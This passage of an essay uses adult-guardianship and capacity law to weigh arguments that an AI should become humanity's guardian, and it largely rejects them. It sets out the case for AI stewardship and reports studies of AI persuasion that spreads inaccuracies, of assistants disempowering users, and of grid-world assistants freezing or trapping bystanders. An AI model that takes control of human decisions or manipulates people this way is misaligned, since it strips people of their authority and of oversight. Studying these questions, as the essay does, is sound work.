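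Medhi's case shows why assessors have to judge capacity one decision at a time, and the same lesson applies to humanity. The claim that humanity cannot be trusted with its future is too vague for any court to try. A petitioner would have to name a decision, such as whether to let laboratories make a virus more contagious, and bring evidence about humanity's capacity to make it.

The presumption of capacity applies too. A judges' guidebook from the American Bar Association (ABA) extends it to adults who are frail, vulnerable or eccentric. The presumption puts the burden of proof on Helen, because Ruth should not have to earn rights she already has. In England, Helen needs to show only that incapacity is more likely than not, whereas the American uniform act requires clear and convincing evidence. The American standard is the better one for AI stewardship, because a judge can correct a mistake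 about Ruth the next year, while a mistake about humanity might be permanent.

The petitioner has more trouble with the Mental Capacity Act's rule that an unwise choice does not prove incapacity. Without that rule, an assessor could find anyone with different values incapable. Ruth's unpaid bills are a good reason to send an examiner, who then has to find out why she didn't pay them. She may have forgotten them, or she may be in a dispute with the electricity company. People who think humanity incapable tend to list wars and environmental disasters, as Viliam did. Like the unpaid bills, these are a reason to investigate, and somebody still has to find out why they happened.

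### Laws that require an impairment

English law also requires that Ruth be unable to decide because something has impaired her mind or brain, or disturbed the way it works. The impairment may be temporary, so a high fever could count. But if Ruth understands her bills and leaves them unpaid because her son threatens never to visit again if she spends the money, she does not lack capacity under the Mental Capacity Act, because her mind is working and the pressure comes from him. English judges can still protect her under an older power, which they use largely to free people like her to make their own decisions.

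Many American laws omit this condition. Under the uniform act's test, as it appears in the Revised Code of Washington's *Basis for appointment of guardian for adult*, the judge considers what Ruth can and cannot manage, whatever the cause, and must also find that a guardian is necessary to prevent a significant risk of harm. Utah Courts define incapacity similarly, measuring it by a person's functional limitations, and neither test requires a diagnosis.

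Requiring a diagnosis gives the judge evidence of a problem besides the decisions that worried Helen, which protects people who are merely odd. But it also singles out people with disabilities, which is part of what the United Nations committee objected to.

It is hard to see what impairment humanity could be diagnosed with. An impairment in the Act's sense makes a mind work worse than minds normally do, so a trait that every healthy adult has cannot be one. This rules out the well-known weaknesses of human judgment, such as overconfidence, loyalty to one's own group and neglect of the distant future. These weaknesses do a lot of damage, but healthy adults have them, including the doctors and judges who assess capacity.

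*What Should We Do With People Who Cannot or Do Not Want to Be Protected From Neurotechnological Threats?* comes closer to a diagnosis. It suggests that advanced societies need more and more cognitive ability to manage their own complexity and emergencies like climate change, and that ageing populations may be supplying less of it. The evidence for the second claim is that processing speed and some kinds of memory tend to decline with normal ageing. This decline in individuals does not show that a society has less cognitive ability as its average age rises, since the same society may have more graduates, better records and faster computers than it did fifty years ago.

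### What humanity could be measured against

Helen sees her mother Ruth's confusion as a decline because she remembers when Ruth did the accounts for the whole family. Some wards have had a severe intellectual disability from birth, so assessors compare them with other adults instead of with their own past. Neither comparison is possible for humanity, because there is no healthier humanity to compare it with and no earlier time when it could do what it now cannot.

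Humanity's past is a poor standard too, because humanity now faces decisions it has never had to make before. Ruth can be compared with her earlier self because her bills are much the same as they were when she could pay them. People in 1850 were safer from their own mistakes in the sense that they couldn't have destroyed civilisation, but only because they lacked the means. They also tolerated slavery over much of the world and had no idea what caused cholera, and few of us would expect their statesmen to have handled nuclear weapons better than ours have.

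Ord compares humanity to an adolescent, so his baseline is instead the mature humanity it may become. Nobody has seen a mature humanity, so nobody can say how far short of it we are. Treating people as immature also has a bad history. *A Millian Case for Censoring Vaccine Misinformation* recalls that John Stuart Mill excluded children and what he called "backward" societies from his defence of liberty. The world has since rejected unreadiness as a ground for ruling a people.

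A second possible baseline is an ideal decision-maker, who knows all the relevant facts, reasons without error and cares about everyone affected. Humanity falls far short of this ideal, but so does every individual, including the judges who rule on guardianship. If falling short counted as incapacity, the presumption of capacity would be false for everyone. Bromwich and Millum hold that any account of competence must count most mentally mature adults as competent, which this baseline would not do. An ideal can still be useful for working out which choice would be best.

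The remaining standard of comparison is the AI itself. It may well be better than people at predicting epidemics or drafting treaties, and a petitioner could use the difference to measure humanity's incapacity. Helen could likewise argue that she handles investments better than her mother does, but a judge would tell her that this is irrelevant, because the court has to find out whether Ruth can manage. The comparison also lets the proposed guardian set the standard that the ward has to meet, so humanity would be judged less capable every time the AI improved, even if people had not changed.

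### Wikler's argument about the gifted

The philosopher Daniel Wikler examined this kind of comparison in "Paternalism and the Mildly Retarded" (1979). The title uses the term of its day for people with mild intellectual disabilities, who could lose the right to marry, sign contracts or run their own finances, supposedly for their own protection. Wikler asked what entitled people of normal intelligence to impose these restrictions.

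Normal people might justify running the lives of people with mild disabilities by saying that they are more intelligent and therefore make better decisions. This treats competence as relative, so that a large enough lead in intelligence gives one person authority over another. Gifted people could then run the lives of normal people, because they are more intelligent still and might make better decisions. Most normal people would reject this, so they need some other reason for running the lives of people with mild disabilities.

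The obvious alternative to a standard of normal functioning is a threshold. A person needs a certain amount of intelligence to understand a lease, and having more makes no difference to whether she may sign it. On this account, normal people may protect people with mild intellectual disabilities, who fall below the threshold, without having to accept the same protection from gifted people, because normal and gifted people are both above it.

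Wikler saw that this only moves the problem, because where the line falls depends on how hard the task is. People could write simpler leases, give everyone a month to change their minds, or limit what anyone can lose by a single signature. Many adults now considered incompetent could then manage. The majority does not make these changes partly because they would inconvenience people who do not need them. A person's incompetence is therefore partly a fact about her and partly a result of how other people have arranged things. Whether it is right to take away her liberty depends on how much inconvenience the rest of society is obliged to accept for her sake, which is a question of justice that cannot be settled by testing her intelligence.

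An invented scale makes the difference between the two views easier to see. Ada, who has a mild intellectual disability, has 40 points of ability. Ben, a typical adult, has 60, Cleo, who is gifted, has 80, and an AI has 200. Suppose that on the relative view, a lead of 20 points is enough for authority. Then, regardless of the lease, Ben may decide for Ada, Cleo may decide for Ben, and the AI may decide for all of them.

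On the threshold view, everything depends on the lease. The table shows who is able to sign for themselves as it gets harder.

| | Points | Simplified lease (needs 35) | Ordinary lease (needs 50) | Complicated lease (needs 70) | Lease that software rewrites hourly (needs 150) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 40 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Ben | 60 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Cleo | 80 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
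| AI | 200 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

With an ordinary lease, the AI's 200 points give it no authority over Ben, because he has ten more than he needs. If landlords switch to the complicated lease, Ben becomes incapable even though his score hasn't changed, and with the last lease, so does Cleo. A bank does something similar to Ruth when it closes its counter and tells her to use an app.

Thirty years after his first paper, Wikler applied the argument to people who might one day improve their own minds. Hanson (2009) quotes the chapter at length in *Future Incompetence*. Wikler observed that people with mild disabilities may not seem slow on certain farms but do in the city, because the majority has arranged city life to suit itself. He then asked whether people with enhanced intelligence would be within their rights to take away everyone else's rights, presumably with humane intentions.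 He answered, "In a word: yes." He left readers to decide whether to distrust such self-appointed guardians, or whether "the shoes just hurt because they would be on our feet". Hanson put the same challenge to anyone who thinks that a superior mind justifies ruling other people's lives.

*The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes a political version of the same worry. Most people think ordinary adults may set up democratic institutions that some adults with cognitive disabilities cannot understand. By the same reasoning, beings with far greater abilities might be entitled to set up institutions that ordinary people cannot understand.

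*Protecting civil Liberties in a cognitively enhanced future* (2023) answers Wikler by appealing to classical liberalism, which allows the competent to restrict the incompetent for their own good but does not allow the enhanced to restrict the normal. This answers the relative view, but it is less clear that it answers the cases in the last two columns of the table, where normal people no longer have the ability the task requires. Bromwich and Millum suggest a firmer basis. On their account, a person has a claim against being overruled for her own good if she is able to be responsible for her decisions. The presence of someone more intelligent does not make her less responsible for them.

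Their account is awkward for people who cite wars as proof that humanity is incapable. Most of us blame the leaders who start wars, which means we think they could have decided otherwise and are answerable for what they did. Nobody blames Ruth for taking her heart tablets twice. A petitioner who blames the leaders and also wants them declared incapable has to explain how someone can be answerable for a decision they were incapable of making.

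### When someone makes the task harder

Wikler's second point matters more for AI stewardship than his first. New technology could make humanity's decisions too difficult for anyone to follow, for instance by speeding up finance or warfare beyond human reaction times. People would then be incapable of making those decisions by the functional test. But whoever built the technology would have caused that incapacity, and the builder might be the same company that offered to supply the guardian. If Helen had replaced her mother's telephone and cooker with devices that Ruth couldn't work, and then petitioned for guardianship because Ruth couldn't cook or call for help, a sensible judge would order Helen to put the old ones back.

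Wikler's problem is one of justice between different people because making life simpler for Ada burdens Ben and Cleo, who would manage perfectly well with the ordinary lease. If AI threatened to make everyone incapable, the people who bore the burden of keeping some decisions slow and simple, perhaps by waiting longer for new medicines, would be largely the same people who kept their authority as a result. It would be odd to tell them that the burden was too great for their own good.

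However, not all difficulty comes from human choices. People cannot make a natural virus or an asteroid's orbit any simpler, and they cannot easily withdraw a dangerous technique once thousands of laboratories know it. A petitioner would do best to focus on decisions like these, where the task is hard and nobody can make it easier.

### The reply from a purely functional test

For such decisions, a defender of AI stewardship can say that no baseline is needed. If Ruth leaves the gas on every night and cannot take in a warning about it, a judge in Washington can see that she is unable to do something she must do to stay alive, without knowing how often a normal person leaves the gas on. Likewise, if humanity cannot take in and act on information about engineered pandemics, it fails the test, whether or not another humanity would pass.

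The defender can add that the stakes are enormous. *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* (den Hartogh, 2015) observes that assessors in practice require more ability for a decision when a mistake would do more harm. They may accept Ruth's word when she refuses a flu jab but question her closely when she refuses a life-saving operation. On that approach, decisions that could end civilisation should require more ability than any others.

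Den Hartogh's conclusion helps the defender less. He argues that assessors are really weighing several things, including the harm, the decision's place in the person's values, her abilities, and how far overruling her would infringe her autonomy. He thinks they should do this openly instead of presenting the result as a finding about a threshold. The possible harm to humanity is greater than in any ordinary case, but so is the infringement, since it would affect everyone alive. A petitioner who required greater ability because the stakes are higher would also have to weigh the greater infringement.

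The functional test also depends on comparison more than its wording suggests, because somebody has to decide how much ability is enough. *Assessing the Competence of Persons With Alzheimer's Disease in Providing Informed Consent* describes a study of consent to take part in research, in which people with Alzheimer's disease and a comparison group of healthy volunteers took the same standard test. Most of the comparison group got everything right. When the researchers based the pass marks on that group's scores, 84 per cent of the people with Alzheimer's (31 people) fell short on at least one ability. When they based the pass marks on expert judgment, 62 per cent (23 people) did. The researchers could set defensible pass marks in either way because they had healthy volunteers and experienced assessors, but there is no healthy comparison group for humanity as a whole.

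Experienced assessors do not always agree with each other, either. In *Consistency of physician judgments of capacity to consent in mild Alzheimer's disease*, Marson and colleagues (1997) filmed 45 older people, 16 healthy and 29 with mild Alzheimer's disease, in a standard interview about consent to medical treatment. Five physicians experienced in such assessments watched the films without knowing who had Alzheimer's and judged each person competent or incompetent. They reached 98 per cent agreement on the healthy people and 56 per cent on the patients. Because some agreement happens by chance, the researchers also calculated kappa, a statistic that is 0 when assessors agree no more often than chance would predict and 1 when they agree perfectly. For the patients, kappa was 0.14, which the researchers could not distinguish from chance.

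Agreement was higher in a later study. Marson and colleagues (2000), in *Consistency of physicians' legal standard and personal judgments of competency*, again used five physicians, who watched films of 10 healthy older people and 21 people with mild or moderate Alzheimer's. The physicians first judged each person by five specific legal standards, then gave their own verdict. Agreement on the patients' competence rose to 76 per cent, and kappa to 0.48. The physicians agreed most (84 per cent) on whether a patient had expressed a choice, and least (67 per cent) on whether the patient appreciated its consequences. Some of the improvement may be because half the patients had moderate dementia and might have been easier to judge. Still, a clear standard seems to help a good deal. The question remains open, and *Project DECIDE II*, a trial of help with advance care decisions for people with dementia,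 includes a comparison of care managers' capacity judgments with those of physicians and psychotherapists.

These studies are small, and they do not show that incapacity is a matter of opinion. The physicians had no trouble judging the healthy volunteers, and presumably would have had none with someone in a coma, but they had difficulty with people near the threshold of incapacity. Humanity has put telescopes into space and runs most of its hospitals reasonably well, so if it is incapable of certain decisions, it is surely a borderline case. There is also no legal standard for assessing humanity's capacity, and every available assessor would be either a human, and so part of the ward, or an AI that might become the guardian.

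### Bad judgment and bad coordination

Suppose an examiner tested humanity for the four abilities anyway, on the question of pandemics. Many people understand how a dangerous virus could escape from a laboratory, and libraries retain the information. People have weighed the risks and benefits of research on such viruses at length, and have disagreed about them. The clearest failure would be in communicating a decision, which humanity has no way to do. But individual people can communicate their decisions. Humanity can't because nobody has the authority to speak for it, as one would expect if it is not a single agent.

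Many of humanity's worst results come about in this way, without anyone misunderstanding anything. In the earlier example of five polluting countries, each gets 2*q* − *q*² − *Q*² from its own pollution *q* and the total *Q*. When each looks after only itself, it pollutes 1/6 and gets about −0.39. If each polluted only 1/26, each would get about 0.04. All five governments may know this, but none can reach the better result alone, because a country that cuts its pollution while the others don't bears the whole loss from the cut and gets only a fifth of the benefit.

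Now let them sign a treaty under which every country pays a charge of 20/13, or about 1.54, for each unit it pollutes. The money goes back to them in equal sums that they fix in advance, so no country can increase its refund by polluting more. A country now does best for itself where

2 − 2*q* − 2*Q* − 20/13 = 0

and with five identical countries, so that *Q* = 5*q*, this gives *q* = 1/26. The treaty produces the best result for all of them. No government has become wiser or kinder, and nobody has taken over its decisions. The countries needed a way to hold each other to an agreement, much as Ruth, in the case of the threatening son, needed somebody to deal with her son.

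A treaty like this needs an enforcer, and a defender of AI stewardship may suggest using an AI. Perhaps that is right, but the AI would not be the signatories' guardian, because they would have chosen the terms it enforces. A bailiff who collects what the parties to a contract agreed to pay is not their guardian either. The case for an AI enforcer would rest on the signatories' consent, so no one would have to prove them incapable.

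### Successes and failures

Humanity has had some impressive successes. In 1967 the World Health Organization intensified its campaign against smallpox, which was still killing very large numbers of people every year. The Soviet Union had first proposed eradicating the disease, and both it and the United States supplied vaccine during the Cold War. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in 1977. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that common refrigerants and aerosol gases could destroy the ozone layer. British scientists reported the hole over Antarctica in 1985, and governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol two years later. The treaty restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that did not join, so countries had little to gain by staying out.

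These successes do not show that humanity can manage everything, any more than Ruth's skill at choosing her visitors shows that she can manage her tablets. Both problems were also easier than some others. Smallpox had no animal host, and the vaccine worked well. Fairly few companies made the ozone-destroying chemicals, and they could develop substitutes.

Climate change is harder because almost everyone burns fossil fuels and the benefits of burning less go mostly to other people. Governments signed a climate treaty in 1992, yet yearly carbon dioxide emissions are now more than 50% higher than in 1990. The Soviet Union had proposed eradicating smallpox, so its government evidently understood how terrible the disease was. But after joining the 1972 convention against biological weapons, which had no inspectors, it secretly produced smallpox as a weapon. The four cases suggest that the main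 difficulty was making agreements hold, since people understood the danger in all of them and did best where cooperating took little sacrifice or cheating would hurt the cheater.

But some failures are failures of judgment. Doctors warned in the 1920s that adding lead to petrol would poison people, and the last country to sell leaded petrol for cars stopped only in 2021. Any government could have banned it alone and had healthier children within a few years, so the lack of a treaty doesn't excuse the delay. Companies that profited from the lead did a lot to confuse the issue, but regulators who had access to the evidence still believed the wrong people for decades.

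Leaded petrol did enormous harm, but people could discover the mistake and correct it country by country. A defender of AI stewardship should worry most about a similar misjudgment that could not be corrected, such as releasing a technology that nobody could withdraw. Such cases would provide the strongest evidence of incapacity, but that evidence would cover only a few decisions, and the defender would still have to show that people could not make them even with help. Just as Helen has to tell the court what help her mother has already had, someone petitioning for AI stewardship would have to say what help humanity has already had.

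## Choosing between supporting humanity and deciding for it

Suppose the judge is satisfied that Ruth cannot manage her tablets. Helen's petition can still fail if something milder than a guardian would solve the problem. A pharmacist could pack the tablets by day of the week, and a neighbour could ring every morning to remind her. If that would be enough, Ruth keeps her rights, however confused she is. Lawyers call this the least restrictive alternative rule.

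Losing the right to decide is a serious harm in itself, and the rule exists so that Ruth suffers it only when nothing less would keep her safe. According to the National Center for State Courts' *Supported Decision-making as an Alternative to Guardianship*, once a court removes someone's decision-making rights, that person has no enforceable right to take part in the process.

Minnesota law requires judges to confirm that milder help would not work before they appoint a guardian, but only 64 per cent of the state's judicial officers surveyed said they always do so (Minnesota Department of Human Services, *Supported Decision Making in Minnesota*, 2025). *Supported Decision Making Pilot* (Pell and Mulkern, 2016) cites survey data on adults with intellectual or developmental disabilities who receive public services, of whom 8 per cent had a guardian in Louisiana and 84 per cent in Missouri.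 Differences in need are unlikely to explain so large a gap, so habit also seems to matter a great deal.

The benevolent-guardian argument includes the premise that no milder help would be enough for humanity. A defender of AI stewardship who appeals to the moral authority of guardianship law can't assume this premise the way some judges apparently do about individual adults.

### How a supported decision-making agreement works

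Ruth could sign a document that names her supporters and lists the decisions they will help with. She might choose Helen for money and the neighbour for letters. The Minnesota department says any such scheme should leave legal authority with the person being supported, let her join and leave freely, involve her actively in each decision, and produce decisions that others will generally have to honour.

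Families practiced supported decision-making long before it had a name. Kohn (2021) observes that it needs no statute, although laws that claim to "allow" it are multiplying. Some of those laws restrict who can make a formal agreement. In Nevada, an adult with a disability must enter the agreement voluntarily and understand its nature and effect, according to the legislative digest of *An Act relating to guardianship*. A person with very advanced dementia could not meet that condition.

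Pell and Mulkern evaluated an early American pilot in western Massachusetts, in which nine adults with intellectual or developmental disabilities each chose two to ten supporters. In just over a year, they used the arrangement for 72 decisions, including 19 about health care and 15 about money. All nine called it a positive experience, the evaluators found no abuse or financial exploitation resulting from it, and a court ended one participant's guardianship. But the nine were volunteers who already had people involved in their lives, and all communicated mainly by speech. The Center for Public Representation's *Expanded Massachusetts SDM Pilot* describes a later scheme that reached around 30 people.

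Between July 2024 and September 2025, five organisations in a larger Minnesota programme gave direct help to 567 people who had a guardian or might soon get one. They helped 71 people to set up a less restrictive arrangement, regain some rights or end a guardianship. The evaluators caution that their study design can't show the programme's impact, and they did not measure whether anyone's life improved.

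Most of this evidence comes from people with lifelong disabilities, but Ruth has dementia. *Shared decision-making for people living with dementia in extended care settings* (Daly, Bunn and Goodman, 2018) reviewed 19 studies and concluded that people with cognitive impairment often want to take part in decisions about their everyday care, and often can. There is less evidence about which kinds of help work. *Enhancing shared and surrogate decision making for people living with dementia* (Geddis-Regan, Errington and colleagues, 2020) looked for tested ways of improving health-care decisions and found only eight studies that met its criteria. *Supported Decision-Making Interventions in Mental Healthcare* (Francis, Hazelton and Wilson, 2024) notes that many mental health professionals accept supported decision-making in principle, while patients widely report being left out.

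So supported decision-making is feasible for some people, but nobody knows how many guardianships it could replace. In court, that uncertainty should count against Helen, because she has to prove that milder help would fail. It should count even more heavily against a petitioner for AI stewardship, because far fewer people have tried to use AI to support a whole society's decisions than have tried to help someone like Ruth.

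### What support for a whole society could look like

Since humanity cannot speak as a whole, the help would have to go to those who make decisions now: voters, parliaments, governments and intergovernmental bodies. An AI could explain a draft treaty to legislators in their own languages, forecast its effects, or check factory records for signs of cheating. For this to count as support, people would have to choose their AI helpers, be able to dismiss them, and make the final decision themselves. They should also have more than one helper. Many people in the Massachusetts pilot thought that having several supporters made exploitation less likely, and a government that consulted AI systems from rival developers would at least notice when their answers differed.

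The best-known experiment in this kind of support is Google DeepMind's "Habermas Machine", named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that legitimate decisions come from free and reasoned discussion. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues described it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, published in *Science* in 2024. Each member of a small group privately wrote an opinion on a question of British public policy. One language model drafted many possible statements for the group, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system used these predictions to simulate an election and showed the group the winning statement. The members wrote criticisms of it, the system produced revised statements in the same way, and the members chose among them.

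More than 5,000 people took part across the experiments. For comparison, the researchers paid some participants to act as mediators and write group statements. Members preferred the machine's statement 56 per cent of the time, and outside judges rated the machine's statements as clearer and fairer. Members' opinions moved closer together after the exercise, which did not happen when people only read each other's views. The revised statements gave weight to minority criticisms while still following the majority. The researchers found similar results in an online citizens' assembly whose members reflected the British population.

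A 56 per cent preference is a modest lead over amateur mediators, and a professional might have done better. The system also could not check facts, so a group could agree on something false. Agreeing on a paragraph does not commit anyone to act on it. The five polluting countries in the earlier example could all have endorsed a good statement about pollution and continued to pollute.

Later research suggests that many people would rather not have this kind of help. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, ran a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. They told some that AI would carry out tasks such as moderating a public discussion, and told others that humans would. Those told about AI were less willing to take part and expected a worse discussion. They were reacting to a description, and might change their minds after using such a system.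 But support can't replace a guardian if people refuse it, just as a neighbour's morning call doesn't help Ruth if she won't answer the telephone.

Adelstein's case for a handoff rests partly on threats that develop faster than people can think. A citizens' assembly could not meet during a cyberattack that lasts four seconds, for example. But people can decide some responses in advance. American stock exchanges normally stop all trading for fifteen minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7 per cent in a day. A computer triggers the halt, but people chose the rule and can change it. A fast AI defence could work the same way. The argument from speed therefore supports AI stewardship only for threats that are both too fast for people to handle and too unfamiliar for them to write rules about beforehand. Such threats may exist, but they make up a much smaller part of human affairs than war or technology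 as a whole.

### When support becomes control

Whoever reads Ruth's letters to her has a good deal of power over what she decides. If the hospital writes to offer an operation or a course of tablets, and the neighbour reading her the letter mentions only the operation, Ruth will choose the operation. She keeps all her legal rights and signs the form herself, but the neighbour has made the decision.

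AI systems can influence many people at once in this way. In *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), nearly 77,000 British adults talked with 19 language models about political issues. Changes to a model's training and instructions could make it considerably more persuasive, but the changes that did so also tended to make its claims less accurate. A government that used such a system to explain a policy might win public agreement by spreading inaccurate claims.

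Evidence also comes from ordinary use. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's AI assistant, from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic. The paper calls a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that she has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgments that are not authentically her own, or acts against her values. Transcripts seldom show what a person really values, so the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to disempower the user. A language model graded this potential in each relevant conversation from none to severe. A conversation would be graded severe if, for example, the AI confirmed a user's delusions about a government plot or a user handed over all her moral judgments to the AI.

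Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which the AI might distort the user's view of reality, appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The other two kinds, which concern values and actions, were rarer, but each still appeared in more than one in 10,000. About 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential to disempower the user, compared with less than 1 per cent of those about software. The researchers also found signs of actual harm. In 0.048 per cent of conversations users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018 per cent they had apparently acted against their own values. Some, for example, sent a message the AI had written for them and then regretted it, with comments like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, since people who regret following an AI's advice may never return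 to say so.

The study looked at individual users of one company's product, one conversation at a time, so it does not show that whole societies are handing their decisions to AI. Not every kind of dependence counts as disempowerment, either. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people who can no longer navigate by the stars because they have satellite navigation, but still get where they want to go.

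Their most worrying result for anyone designing support is that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower them. This came from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had chosen to rate. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs also approved more often than average. Approval fell well below average only where there were signs that the AI had led people to act or judge against their own values, and those signs often included regret.

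The Massachusetts evaluators relied heavily on what participants told them, and all nine were satisfied. That is reassuring about those nine people, who also had relatives and care managers watching. But if an AI advised every government, asking people whether they liked its advice would not show whether it was still only advising them or had started deciding for them. It would be more useful to know how often ministers rejected a recommendation, whether they could explain a decision without the AI's help, and what happened when someone switched it off for a week.

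### Predicting what the ward would have chosen

If support fails, someone has to decide for the ward. Under the uniform act, Helen has to start with what Ruth would have chosen, but relatives are not very good at predicting this. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* (Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler, 2006) reviewed 16 studies that asked patients what treatment they would want in hypothetical situations and asked their chosen or likely surrogates to guess the answers. Across 2,595 pairs, the surrogates guessed correctly 68 per cent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate, nor were those who had already discussed the patient's wishes.

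A year later the same three researchers tested a single rule as a substitute for a relative's judgment. The rule was to assume that people want life-saving treatment if it offers at least a 1 per cent chance that they will be able to reason, remember and communicate again. It predicted patients' choices about as well as their surrogates did, though it used no information about the individual patient.

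An AI that had read a patient's letters might do better than either. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposed training a language model on a patient's writing and records of her past choices to estimate what she would want. The paper presented a design and an ethical case for it, but did not test it on patients. If the design works, an AI would have an advantage over Helen at the task the law gives priority, and a defender of AI stewardship can fairly count that in the AI's favour.

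A program can be accurate on average and still fail everyone in a minority. If 80 of 100 patients would refuse a ventilator and 20 would want one, a program that always predicts refusal is right 80 per cent of the time. That beats the relatives in the review, but the program is wrong about all 20 patients who want the ventilator. One of those patients would be better off with a daughter who is wrong more often on average but knows that her mother is unusual. An AI that decided for everyone would similarly risk serving the majority well while neglecting the same people every time.

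Even an excellent predictor of wishes needs settled wishes to predict. Researchers can check a guess about Ruth against her own answers while she can still give them, and Helen can look back over twenty years of payments to the animal shelter. Humanity has no such record of a settled will. On many of the questions an AI guardian would face, such as whether to create digital minds or how far to alter human genes, most people have never formed a view. On older questions, opinion has changed enormously. A guardian who followed what most people wanted in 1800 would probably have denied women the vote, and there is no obvious reason to prefer the wishes of 2026 to those of 2126. Ruth's values also changed over her life, but the law has a natural reference point in the time before she lost capacity, and humanity has no equivalent.

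An AI could instead predict what each of eight billion people would choose and combine the answers. It would then run into the discursive dilemma, and the AI or its designers would have to choose how to resolve it.

### Deciding what is best for humanity

When Helen can't tell what Ruth would have wanted, she has to do what is best for Ruth. Philosophers disagree about what makes a life go well. Some think it is pleasure and the absence of pain, some think it is getting what one wants, and others think things like friendship and knowledge are good for us whether or not we want or enjoy them. Helen can ignore this disagreement, because on all these views it is good for Ruth to be warm and to take the right number of tablets.

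An adult's guardian can ignore the disagreement between theories of well-being partly because her powers are so small. She chooses between one care home and another. A guardian with enough power could do things about which the theories sharply disagree. Suppose an AI invented a harmless drug that would keep everyone content for life but leave them with little curiosity or ambition. If pleasure is all that matters, the AI should probably put the drug in the water supply. If knowledge and achievement matter in themselves, doing so would be a catastrophe. If getting what we want is what matters, the answer depends on whether we count the wants people had before taking the drug or those they would have afterwards.

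The same happens with other large questions, such as how many people there should be, or how much digital minds should count. The more an AI guardian could do, the more its theory of the good would matter. A judge in Ruth's case never has to decide which theory of the good is correct, and doing so would mean rejecting the teachings of some of the world's religions.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

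In 2004 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed coherent extrapolated volition, a way to avoid building anyone's present theory of the good into a powerful AI. The AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish to be, and had grown up further together. It would act only where these extrapolated wishes agreed.

In one of his examples, a man called Fred wants a diamond and has to pick one of two boxes. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and cares about Fred would hand him box B, since he would ask for it if he knew. This is close to substituted judgment, and hard to object to. Helen does the same when she stops her mother, Ruth, from eating something Ruth doesn't know is mouldy.

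Extrapolating people's wishes becomes a problem when it goes further than supplying one missing fact, mainly because there may be no single answer to what people would want after so much improvement. Two people who learned the same things in a different order, or talked them over with different friends, might end up with different values, and nobody has shown that a devout Catholic and an atheist would converge if they thought for a thousand years. If people's improved wishes did not agree, Yudkowsky's AI would do very little. If the designers adjusted the procedure until the wishes agreed, the result would depend as much on the procedure as on what people wanted.

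The Ruth whose wishes Helen tries to follow existed, and other people knew her, so an old friend can tell the court if Helen gets her wrong. The improved humanity has never existed, so nobody can correct the AI in that way. If people protested that they did not want what the AI was doing, it could reply, perhaps sincerely, that they would want it if they knew more. Nobody who knew less than the AI, which would include everyone it governed, could show that it was mistaken.

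### Keeping people's options open

Some researchers have looked for a goal an AI could pursue without knowing what people want. They propose that it should keep people able to bring about many different outcomes and let them choose. They call this ability empowerment and measure it in bits. If Ruth has four equally likely actions, each leading reliably to a different result, her empowerment is 2 bits, because it takes two yes-or-no questions to find out which one she chose. If somebody locks a door so that all four actions lead to the same result, her empowerment is zero.

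This works less well when more than one person is affected. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025), in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, built simple simulated worlds, each a five-by-five grid with walls and movable boxes. Each world contained a user, a bystander and an AI assistant that tried to help only the user. The researchers generated 400 layouts at random and divided them equally among four kinds of assistant. They trained each assistant in two ways, either to increase the user's empowerment or to infer her goal and help her reach it. An assistant counted as disempowering the bystander if the bystander had less empowerment with it than with an assistant that acted at random.

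The table gives the share of layouts in which this happened.

| What the assistant could do | Trained to empower the user | Trained to infer the user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The assistants' goal did not include the bystander, and nobody told them to harm the bystander. One pushed boxes towards the bystander's target square and then sat on it for the rest of the run. Another left a bystander trapped in a corner because moving the box would not have helped the user. The figure of 96 per cent comes from assistants that kept freezing the bystander when the user was nearby. Yang and colleagues suspect that those assistants treated the bystander's movements as noise that interfered with the user's goal. Assistants trained to empower the user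 had already allowed for a bystander who moved at random, so they had less reason to freeze anyone.

The result comes from tiny artificial worlds in which the simulated bystanders never learned to fight back, but it complicates the claim that support is always milder than guardianship. If every government had an AI adviser loyal to it alone, each would keep its right to decide, but the advisers of larger countries might leave smaller ones without useful options. Anyone looking for the least restrictive alternative has to count the restrictions on bystanders too. A defender of AI stewardship might even use this to argue for a single AI that served everybody, since it would have no bystanders.

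Yang and colleagues tried something like that by training an assistant to increase the sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it in 106 layouts where an assistant that served only the user had disempowered the bystander. It increased the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of these layouts and made no significant difference in the rest. The user reached fewer of her own goals as a result, and the researchers point out that there is no correct answer to how much weight each person should get.

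Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, take up the question of weights. A simple sum lets a large gain for one person outweigh the loss of another's last real choice. Their objective makes that much harder. They first estimate how well each person could attain a wide range of possible goals, without guessing which of them she actually has, and turn this into a measure of her power *I*, in bits. They then combine everybody's power as

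*P* = −log₂ Σ 2^(−*ξI*)

where the sum runs over all the people and *ξ* sets how strongly the formula protects those with least power. Take two people with 1 bit each, and let *ξ* = 2. Then *P* is 1. If an AI raises one person to 10 bits and leaves the other with none, the simple sum rises from 2 to 10, but *P* falls to just below zero, so an AI that followed the formula would avoid doing this.

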